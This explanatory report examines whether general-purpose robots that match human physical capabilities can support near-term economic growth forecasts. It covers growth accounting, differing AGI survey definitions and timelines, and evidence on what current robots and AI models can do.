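# General-purpose robots that match human capabilities as a basis for near-term economic forecasts

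## What the question means for an economic forecast

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks in ordinary places such as homes, shops, hospitals and building sites, whatever its shape. A human-matching robot is a general-purpose robot that does nearly any physical job a person can do, as reliably and as cheaply. Nobody sells a human-matching robot today, but some economic forecasts assume that one will arrive within a decade, and their growth rates depend heavily on it. Judging that assumption takes some knowledge of both robotics and economic forecasting.

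### How a growth forecast is built

An economy's growth over a year or two depends largely on how much households, firms and governments spend, but over five or ten years it depends mostly on potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce with the workers and equipment it has. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, publishes one of the most widely used estimates of potential output. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that US potential output will grow by an average of 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. At those rates, potential output would be about 23% higher at the end of 2036 than at the end of 2025.

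Three ingredients go into that path, as CBO (2026) explains in a paper on its methods. One is the supply of labour. Another is the capital stock, meaning the buildings, machines, software and other assets that people use to produce things. The last is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined; it rises when a firm finds a way to make more with the same staff and the same machines. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, works from the same list, as OBR sets out in a briefing paper on potential output. The arithmetic that joins the three comes from a model named after the economist Robert Solow:

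output growth = TFP growth + (labour's weight × labour growth) + (capital's weight × capital growth)

The two weights add up to one and roughly match the shares of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. An older projection, CBO (2023), splits its 2023 to 2032 growth forecast for American businesses outside farming into the rates below. Weights of two-thirds on labour and one-third on capital reproduce its total.

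| Ingredient | Growth per year | Weight | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 0.4% | 2/3 | 0.27 |
| Capital services | 2.2% | 1/3 | 0.73 |
| TFP | 1.1% | 1 | 1.10 |
| Output | 2.1% | | 2.10 |

A new technology normally affects an economic forecast in two ways. Firms buy the new equipment, which adds to capital, and they learn to produce more with what they have, which adds to TFP. The effect on TFP is harder to forecast. According to Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, CBO starts from a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years and then adds the effects of anything that departs significantly from those years. Those years already include a great deal of factory automation, so a forecaster who adds extra TFP growth for more robots of the same kind counts their effect twice.

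CBO has made a small adjustment to its forecast for generative AI, software that writes text and code. Its February 2026 outlook cites wider adoption as a source of faster productivity growth. Third Way, a US think tank, puts the adjustment at 0.1 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports the same judgement as a level of output, which is 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI. The two figures agree, since 0.1 points a year adds up to about 1% over ten years. Adjustments of this size matter in official forecasting. The BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* reported that the British forecaster cut its assumption about productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points in November 2025, and that this change alone lowered its growth forecast.

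A baseline forecast gives a single central path. CBO (2026), for example, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. A conditional forecast works out what would happen if a stated scenario came true, without claiming that it will. A technology can be too uncertain to include in a baseline forecast and still deserve a careful conditional one.

### What a human-matching robot would change

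Engineers program a welding arm on a car assembly line to follow one path, and other machinery delivers each car body to the same spot. If a body arrives a few centimetres out of place, the arm may weld the wrong point. In an economic forecast the arm counts as capital, which is where CBO (2019) lists plants and equipment. It makes the workers around it more productive, but adding a tenth arm to a line with work for nine does not increase output. The factory also still needs people to feed the arm parts, repair it and do every job that nobody has rearranged to suit a machine.

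A human-matching robot would also count as equipment in a company's accounts, but it would do a worker's job. Someone could ask it to unload a van in the morning and mop a corridor in the afternoon, with no engineer preparing either place first. Today the labour term in the sum can grow only as fast as births, migration and people's willingness to work allow, and those are weak. CBO expects the share of American adults in the labour force to slip from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036. If firms could manufacture workers, labour growth would depend instead on factories, materials and money. On the weights in the table, each extra percentage point of annual labour growth adds about two-thirds of a point to output growth, even with capital and TFP unchanged.

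Software could do desk work without any robots, and a firm can copy a program for little more than the cost of running it. But no program alone can lift a patient or replace a roof. If desk work became nearly free while physical work stayed scarce, physical jobs could become bottleneck tasks, whose scarcity limits output however cheap everything else becomes. A forecast of very fast growth therefore usually needs an assumption about physical work, stated or not.

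Most of the optimistic forecasts from banks and consultancies did not assume general-purpose robots that match human capabilities, according to *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They treated generative AI as a broadly useful technology, like the steam engine or the internet, and predicted growth closer to 3% a year than 30%.

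### Narrow systems, general systems and borrowed skill

Much of the disagreement about robots is about how wide a range of tasks their skills cover. Narrow machine learning means systems trained for one task or a small family of tasks, which fail outside it. An email spam filter, for example, sorts junk mail well but cannot plan a holiday. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most tasks. An AGI office assistant could run the payroll, draft a contract and learn a new booking system in the same week, as a capable colleague could. Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must also be able to do physical work, such as mending the office sink, and the choice of definition makes a large difference to an economic forecast.

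Transfer lies between the two and means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A person who has learned to make coffee at home can make it in a friend's kitchen, even though the machine is unfamiliar and the cups are in a different cupboard. To show transfer, a robot must likewise succeed in a kitchen where it did not train, however smoothly it moves in the one where it did.

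A robot that appears to work on its own may be teleoperated, meaning that a person is controlling it remotely. Someone wearing a headset in one city can steer a robot's arms as it loads a dishwasher in another. This is a sensible way for companies to record training examples and rescue robots that get stuck, but a teleoperated robot displays its operator's skill, and forecasters still have to count the operator as a worker.

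### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is Moravec's paradox. The standard example is a machine playing a grandmaster on a physical chess board, where choosing a winning move has proved easier than picking up the piece. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find very hard to do in their heads, but didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

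Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had a very long time to refine how animals sense and move, so people do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract thought is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old by his estimate, and evolution has had little time to improve it. Walking across a cluttered room therefore feels easier than algebra, but an engineer who wants to copy both has far more to reproduce for the walking.

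Erdil thinks a skill's evolutionary age only partly explains why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He therefore adds the condition that the skill must have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that it was under strong selection all that time. He thinks the pattern seems paradoxical because people judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it. Almost everyone can walk and grasp, while a few people are many times better than the rest at mathematical research, so research looks harder. On this reasoning, he expected programming to be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery. In his account, the fine dexterity these jobs require protects them, rather than the fact that they are done in person. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person but have little need for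 fine dexterity. He describes the whole account as speculative.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox as a guide to the future. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they discuss only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and this selection produces the apparent pattern. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. He finds it more useful to distinguish closed domains with fully specified rules, like chess, from open ones, where something unplanned can always happen.

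His complaint about sampling weakens the paradox as a general law. It does less to weaken the narrower claim a forecaster needs, which concerns work that employers pay for and not every conceivable task. Computer vision is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the paradox to predict when machines will gain a skill. People used to cite it as a typical hard problem, until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, but suitable chips came much later. Erdil's cat photographs show the same pattern of a gap that lasted for decades and then closed. The paradox describes a long lag in physical skills but doesn't indicate when it will end.

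### Four events that forecasts run together

Suppose a headline announces that a robot can fold laundry. It could be reporting any of four quite different events.

The least demanding standard is a demonstration, in which the robot folds one shirt, once, on a table its makers have prepared, perhaps with an operator out of sight. A dependable robot has to fold whatever comes out of the basket, in homes it has never entered, day after day without human help. Even a small error rate matters, because a robot that succeeds with 95% of items has only about a 36% chance of folding a basket of twenty without a mistake.

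A robot is affordable when a laundry or a household can use it to get work done for no more than it would pay a person, including the cost of repairs, electricity and any remote help. Robots are in wide use when enough of them are working to have a visible effect on national output. A dependable robot can remain too expensive for decades, and even after the price falls, wide use still requires buyers, factories to build the robots, and workplaces willing to change how they operate.

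The waits between these events can be long. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and AI as Normal Technology cites them as a technology whose eventual success was never much in doubt. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Neither case shows how fast robots would spread. Robots that can work in places designed for people might require less rebuilding than electric motors did, which is a reason to expect a shorter wait, although they would also have to be safe around the people there.

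The four events affect different parts of the forecast. A demonstration adds nothing to potential output, but it may attract investors, whose spending on factories counts towards GDP before any robot does useful work. Data centres have already had this effect. Bove reports that they account for much of the 3.9% growth in business investment that CBO projects for 2026. The gain from manufactured labour comes only with wide use. A forecaster who expects that gain at the date of a demonstration leaves out all the delays between the two.

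### The near term, and the order of the work

The near term here means the next five to ten years, the span of most official economic projections. Counted from late 2026, it ends between 2031 and 2036. Over so short a period, a delay of a few years in the wide use of robots changes the forecast a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that robots in wide use add one percentage point a year to growth. If wide use begins at the start of the third year, output after ten years is about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been. If it begins at the start of the ninth year, output is about 2% higher, and a five-year forecast includes none of that gain.

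A forecaster can take the problem in this order:

1. Define the robot precisely, since a looser definition brings the date forward.
2. Measure how far present AI and robots fall short of that definition.
3. Find out why physical skill lags behind, looking at training methods, data and hardware.
4. Judge how soon the gap could close, hearing the case for early arrival and the case for late.
5. Estimate how many robots companies could build after the first capable one, how quickly and at what cost.
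6. Convert that number of robots into economic growth.
7. Decide how much weight the result should have, in the baseline or in a conditional forecast.

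## Defining the robot, and how the definition changes the date

Even with a definition of a human-matching robot, a forecaster must still decide which jobs count, in whose buildings the robot must do them, how fast it must work, how often it may fail, and how much help it may have from people. Making any of these requirements easier brings the forecast date forward, sometimes by decades.

The conditions also affect each other. Suppose a hotel robot takes 90 minutes to clean a room that a cleaner finishes in 30, but costs a sixth as much per hour. Each room then costs half as much. But the rooms have to be cleaned between eleven, when guests leave, and three, when new ones arrive, so the hotel needs three robots for every cleaner it replaces. The amount of human help the robot needs also matters, though a video of it making a bed would not show this. If a remote operator has to take over for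 six minutes in each hour, one operator can look after ten robots. At thirty minutes an hour, the operator can cover only two, which together clean fewer rooms than the operator could in person.

### What five forecasting questions count as success

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, hosts two of the most quoted questions about AGI. One is about "weakly general AI", which needs no body. A single program must pass several tests, including holding a text conversation well enough to pass for human and scoring at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

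The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder, and one of them is physical. The first test in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. The system must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve interview-style programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car using robot arms and written instructions. The researcher Andy Matuschak quotes both Metaculus definitions in his notes, including the requirement that a "unified" system be able to identify objects and report its progress during the assembly.

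One successful assembly is enough. The criteria set no limit on cost and don't require the system to build a second car or do other physical work, such as changing a hospital bed. Metaculus can also settle the question without a demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system could meet the criteria, or if a small committee votes that it does.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a demanding standard, because "every task" includes physical work as well as intellectual work. The survey asks other respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation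 better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions therefore require machines with many kinds of bodies.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI by non-physical work only, so a system could qualify without being able to handle objects. The system must be on sale and able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

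The table gives the latest median for each question, which is the year by which the group puts the chance at 50%. FRI's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Metaculus dates come from a July 2026 copy of the site's list of AGI questions. The AI Impacts dates come from its newest survey, published in September 2026 and reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

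| Question | Needs a body? | Median date | When forecasters answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | No | August 2028 | Reading of 26 July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Yes, to assemble one model car | October 2032 | Reading of 26 July 2026 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Yes, for every physical task | 2042 | December 2024 |
| FRI, AGI | No | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
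| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Yes, for every physical occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

Whether the machine needs a body explains surprisingly little of the order of the dates. FRI's experts give a later date for machines that do non-physical work than AI Impacts' researchers give for machines that do every task. The two dates are inconsistent as a single forecast, because machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at the non-physical ones. The two groups are different people who answered in different years, and FRI adds conditions about sale and agreement that could delay its date. Even so, a forecaster who treated the five medians as stages of one process would have them in an impossible order.

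### Why similar questions get answers decades apart

The most puzzling gap in the table is between two questions from the same survey. Respondents put full automation 56 years after HLMI, though it should be possible no later than HLMI. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that people asked about full automation had tended to give much longer timelines in earlier surveys as well. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap between the two dates has narrowed from about a century in the 2022 survey to 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest one.

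According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. One plausible reason is that "task" brings to mind something short and separate, such as folding a towel, while "occupation" suggests a nurse's whole working day, with interruptions, difficult patients and responsibility if something goes wrong. If so, the later date may be useful evidence of how hard it is to combine tasks into a job. But respondents could also have given a later date because they failed to imagine a world without occupations, and a forecaster can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

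For a near-term forecast, the early part of each answer matters more than the median, and the answers to the two questions are closer there. Researchers in the 2023 round gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians of 2047 and 2116. A forecaster working to 2036 could therefore have read those answers as a chance of just under 10% for full automation and between 10% and 50% for HLMI, which is still a wide range.

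Forecasts can also confuse what machines could do with what firms will use them to do. AI Impacts tells its respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service. If respondents took this literally, even the 2098 date is for when somebody could build the machines, which might be well before employers buy them. But people don't always follow such instructions. A respondent who tries to picture every hospital without nurses may factor in adoption anyway.

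This distinction can change the date by many years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers. His example is Waymo, whose driverless cars carry paying passengers in San Francisco but are a tiny share of the cars there. None of the five questions gives a date for wide use. A demonstration can settle Metaculus's general AI question, and AI Impacts asks about machines that could be cheap and capable if someone built them. FRI requires a product on sale, but few employers would want it for ordinary work at five times a worker's cost.

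FRI's date also depends on how long its panel takes to be persuaded, because members forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the same panel, says readers mistook the results of an earlier question of this type for the probability of an event, when FRI had asked about agreement among panellists. The two can differ a lot. If every member thought an outcome was 60% likely, all of them might name it as the most likely, and a survey of their choices would show 100%.

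FRI's 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Multiplying through gives a rough unconditional forecast:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, seven years after the date that appears in summaries. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. It is still better than 2050 for comparing FRI's panel with AI Impacts' researchers, whose medians don't have that condition.

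### Who answers, and how far to trust them

AI Impacts emailed its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may instead include too many people who are optimistic about their own subject. Nobody knows the net effect. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and the survey's lead researcher argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

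The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked staff at the AI company Anthropic and a sample of US workers the same question about their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of the workers. The difference probably reflects both the groups' views of AI and the kinds of jobs they do. A programmer and a roofer could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give opposite answers, because only the programmer works mainly on a computer.

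Under a loose definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and described AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is small, but the result is compatible with FRI's much later date because the poll's definition sets no cost limit and does not require the system to beat strong professionals in every field.

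Forecasters can trust the direction of change in these surveys more than the dates. AI Impacts has reused almost all of its questions since 2016, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so its results are comparable over time. The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. The date has therefore become almost two decades earlier in eight years, which is a reason not to treat the current figure as settled. The latest answers are from 2024 and don't reflect anything respondents have seen since.

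The median forecast for Metaculus' general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has been much steadier. It was July 2032 in an August 2025 copy of the page, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July 2026. The forecast is still imprecise. In the August 2025 copy, forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date before the end of November 2027 and another 25% to a date after December 2041, so the middle half of their forecast spanned 14 years, which is longer than the whole near term.

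AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the spread of individual answers and combining the questions about tasks and occupations. Earlier summaries had featured only the task question, which asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The recommended approach makes the uncertainty easier to see, but it doesn't show whether respondents asked about tasks or those asked about occupations were closer to the truth. Averaging two contradictory answers also doesn't obviously give a better one.

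### One system, three verdicts

Suppose the hotel robot from earlier goes on sale in 2030, with the operator helping for six minutes an hour. Its software can also hold a long conversation, pass exams and write programs, and its arms have assembled the model car once in a laboratory. The robot costs $4 an hour, compared with $24 for a cleaner.

This qualifies as a general AI system in 2030 under Metaculus's criteria, even though the car took all night to build and the engineers had tried eleven times before.

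FRI's panel would ignore the robot's arms, because its definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and no others. A system whose software beats nearly all accountants and lawyers would still fail if it were worse than a good negotiator at closing a deal. If a software update fixed the negotiating three years later, the system would become AGI in 2033, even though its hands had not improved.

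It is not a human-matching robot in either year. It can clean a hotel room in 90 minutes, at $4 an hour plus $2.40 an hour for the operator's time, which comes to $9.60 per room, against $12 for a cleaner. But on a building site it drops tiles, and it can't fit a pipe behind a wall. The robot has economic value, and a forecaster should count it as a machine that cuts the human time needed for a hotel room from 30 minutes to nine, not as a new worker who could take any physical job.

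### A definition that can carry a forecast

A human-matching robot needs conditions that an outsider could check. These are one reasonable set:

- **Jobs:** it can do at least 90% of the physical tasks in at least 90% of mainly physical occupations.
- **Places:** it works in ordinary workplaces that nobody has rebuilt for it, including places that were not in its training data.
- **Reliability:** it fails or causes accidents no more often than an experienced worker.
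- **Speed:** it meets the deadlines the job already has.
- **Cost:** each finished job costs no more than it would with a worker, counting purchase, repairs, energy and remote help.
- **Human help:** people take over for no more than three minutes in an hour, so one operator can cover 20 robots.
- **Availability:** any employer can buy or hire one.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. The 90% figures are modelled on FRI's definition, but a forecaster can use 80% instead if they adjust both the date and the economic effect to match.

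None of the five survey questions fits this definition. HLMI comes closest, but it is harder to meet because it covers every task, including all desk work, and easier because the machines don't have to be on sale. Its 2042 median is therefore neither an earliest nor a latest date for a human-matching robot, and the full automation question has the same problem.

The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is easy to misuse because its bar is low. In it, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. One reason listed on the page is that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than that. A cheap robot that learns tasks from video but does them badly could still satisfy the headline question.

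A forecast can go wrong by taking the date from one definition and the economic effect from another. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots can perform most of the manual tasks that people can. They say a robot that did this at a fraction of a worker's cost would face nearly unlimited demand, but they don't estimate when such robots will arrive. A forecaster might fill that gap with Metaculus's date of October 2032 for "general AI", but the robotics test in that definition is the assembly of one model car. Combining that date with the demand claim would wrongly assume that a robot able to pass this test could also do most manual tasks.

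In the earlier illustration, robots in wide use add one percentage point a year to growth. If there is no delay between invention and wide use, and the gain begins in January 2033, output at the end of 2036 is about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the gain begins in 2042, AI Impacts' date, output at the end of 2036 is no higher. A forecaster who makes the error of switching definitions therefore adds about 4% to the 2036 economy without having learned anything new about robots. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, avoided this by having them use a single description of what robots could do to judge both the likelihood of a rapid scenario and the growth it would bring.

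The same mistake can also make a forecast too low. The 2098 date forecast for full automation is when the last occupation would become automatable, and the hotel robot would be saving labour long before then. Someone who overlooks this may leave robots out of forecasts for the 2030s.

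## Measuring what AI and robots can do now

As of late 2026, AI is much closer to matching people at office work than at kitchen work. Forecasters need to measure the two separately, because some of them assume that software able to do office work will soon be able to control a robot too.

### Work without a body

People sometimes describe today's AI as narrow machine learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026.

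In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps available. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but an employer would buy the whole system, so the higher score may better indicate what Astra can do on problems of this kind.

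METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in 2026. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so nobody knows how far the newest models exceed that. Most of the tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate is lower than all but a few employers would accept from staff.

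Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a broader sign of generality in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Models' scores on different tests are highly correlated, which is what a general ability would produce. However, developers can also train their models towards the tests, which raises scores more than the underlying skills.

Critics of current AI mostly make a different complaint. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, Expansión reported the same month. Both could be right without the models being narrow, because a system can have a far wider range than a spam filter and still lack something important that people have, perhaps the ability to learn on the job. In July,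 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and AI systems struggled to improve by playing it. AI systems also make too many mistakes. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, still fail in roughly one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A forecaster can fairly call the strongest models general but unreliable.

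Language models' general ability has not carried over to controlling robot bodies by itself. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models direct control of a simulated robot arm and set them simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many completed none. No model got a simulated humanoid to its feet from a collapsed position. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command.

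The models did much better when they supervised a separate program already trained to move the arm. Even then, the pair generally did worse than that program alone, although the strongest models helped with tasks it could not manage by itself. These tests predate Astra, and scores have been rising with each generation, but the tests still show that a forecaster cannot infer a robot's abilities from a model's exam results.

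### Epoch's fourteen tasks

The most systematic assessment of physical skill comes from Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, which Epoch AI published in February. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and looked for the best robot at each one, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which rules out teleoperated machines and most of the arms now working in factories. For each task they examined how often the robot succeeded, how fast it worked, what it cost and whether it showed transfer. Then they gave the task one of five grades:

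- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task, and its core skills remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task in a controlled setting with reasonable reliability, and a company could consider using them.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
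- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards for safety and quality.

| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Main limitation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production | The place has to suit the robot |
| Inspect and monitor underwater | Production | About two hours of battery life |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Small zones in a handful of cities |
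| Transport a person inside a building | Pilot | Fixed, mapped buildings |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use only for uniform items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Frequent failures on the first try |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A quarter of human speed |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | No success shown with new locks |
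| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | No attempt inside a cramped case |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot did all three parts of the job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot took the bag out of an indoor bin |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and no test on new plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No pasta, no salad and no new recipes |
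| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person drove in the screws |

All three navigation tasks reached at least the pilot grade, but only one of the tasks that involve handling objects did. Rivière and Denain attribute this to how much error each kind of task allows. An error of 10 centimetres is harmless when a robot crosses a room but too large when it reaches for a glass.

The list probably makes robots look more capable of physical work overall than they are. Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because enough demonstrations existed to judge them, which leaves out jobs that nobody has tried to give a robot. They also graded the best machine for each task separately, whereas a robot that matched humans would need most of these skills at once. The underwater vehicle, for example, cannot fold a towel. The grades also depend on how strictly they worded each task. They count cooking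 as early research partly because their version requires the robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations.

### Five tasks in detail

Warehouse work shows what robots can do when a company controls their surroundings. Vulcan, a fixed arm that Amazon uses, takes items from storage and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan handles many kinds of objects, but it works in an area without people. Another warehouse robot, Stretch, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to each container.

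The evidence for parcel sorting was weaker. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, released an uncut one-hour video of a robot turning parcels so that a scanner could read their barcodes. The robot was about 95% accurate and recovered from its mistakes, but it took roughly four times as long as an average worker. Figure didn't test it on unfamiliar kinds of parcel.

For laundry, the success rate depends on the garment. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds robot foundation models, reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about five times as long as a person on simple items and at least ten times as long on jeans. It also folded 50 items it had never seen, in a home it had never entered. DYNA Robotics had the best endurance record. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human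 help, at about 60% of human speed. The company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But napkins and towels are flat and uniform, and much easier to fold than a basket of family laundry.

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of 15 everyday challenges for robots. He expected the hardest to take a year or more, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. One challenge was to use a key, which takes great precision. The company's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, about five times more slowly than a person would. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and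 they beat it*, Holson had assumed that a robot would need to feel forces to insert a key, but learned that this one relied entirely on cameras. He was impressed, but warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Its success rate averaged only about 52% across the challenges, so completing a challenge did not mean that it could do the task reliably.

Cooking had the widest gap between what robots did in videos and what the job requires. Robots had grilled meat, cooked shrimp, and made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich. The sandwich took about 2.5 times as long as it would take a person. In the grilling demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. No robot had used one recipe to learn another, and Rivière and Denain couldn't establish how reliable most of these systems were.

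Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The longer day makes up for only part of the difference. A robot working at a quarter of human speed does five hours' worth of human work in 20 hours, and it would have to reach 40% of human speed to match an eight-hour shift. Speed matters less in homes, where a robot can fold laundry slowly while everyone is out. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck for household robots, because homes keep changing. Some warehouses and factories can do without it because their owners can arrange the space to suit the robot.

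### Results since February

Figure has since published a test of whether its robot's skills transfer to unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it took a humanoid running its new Helix 2.5 model into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. It had practised these three tasks elsewhere, but the toys, towels and bedding were new to it.

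Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict scoring rules. In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished job and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from recordings of people completed about 9%.

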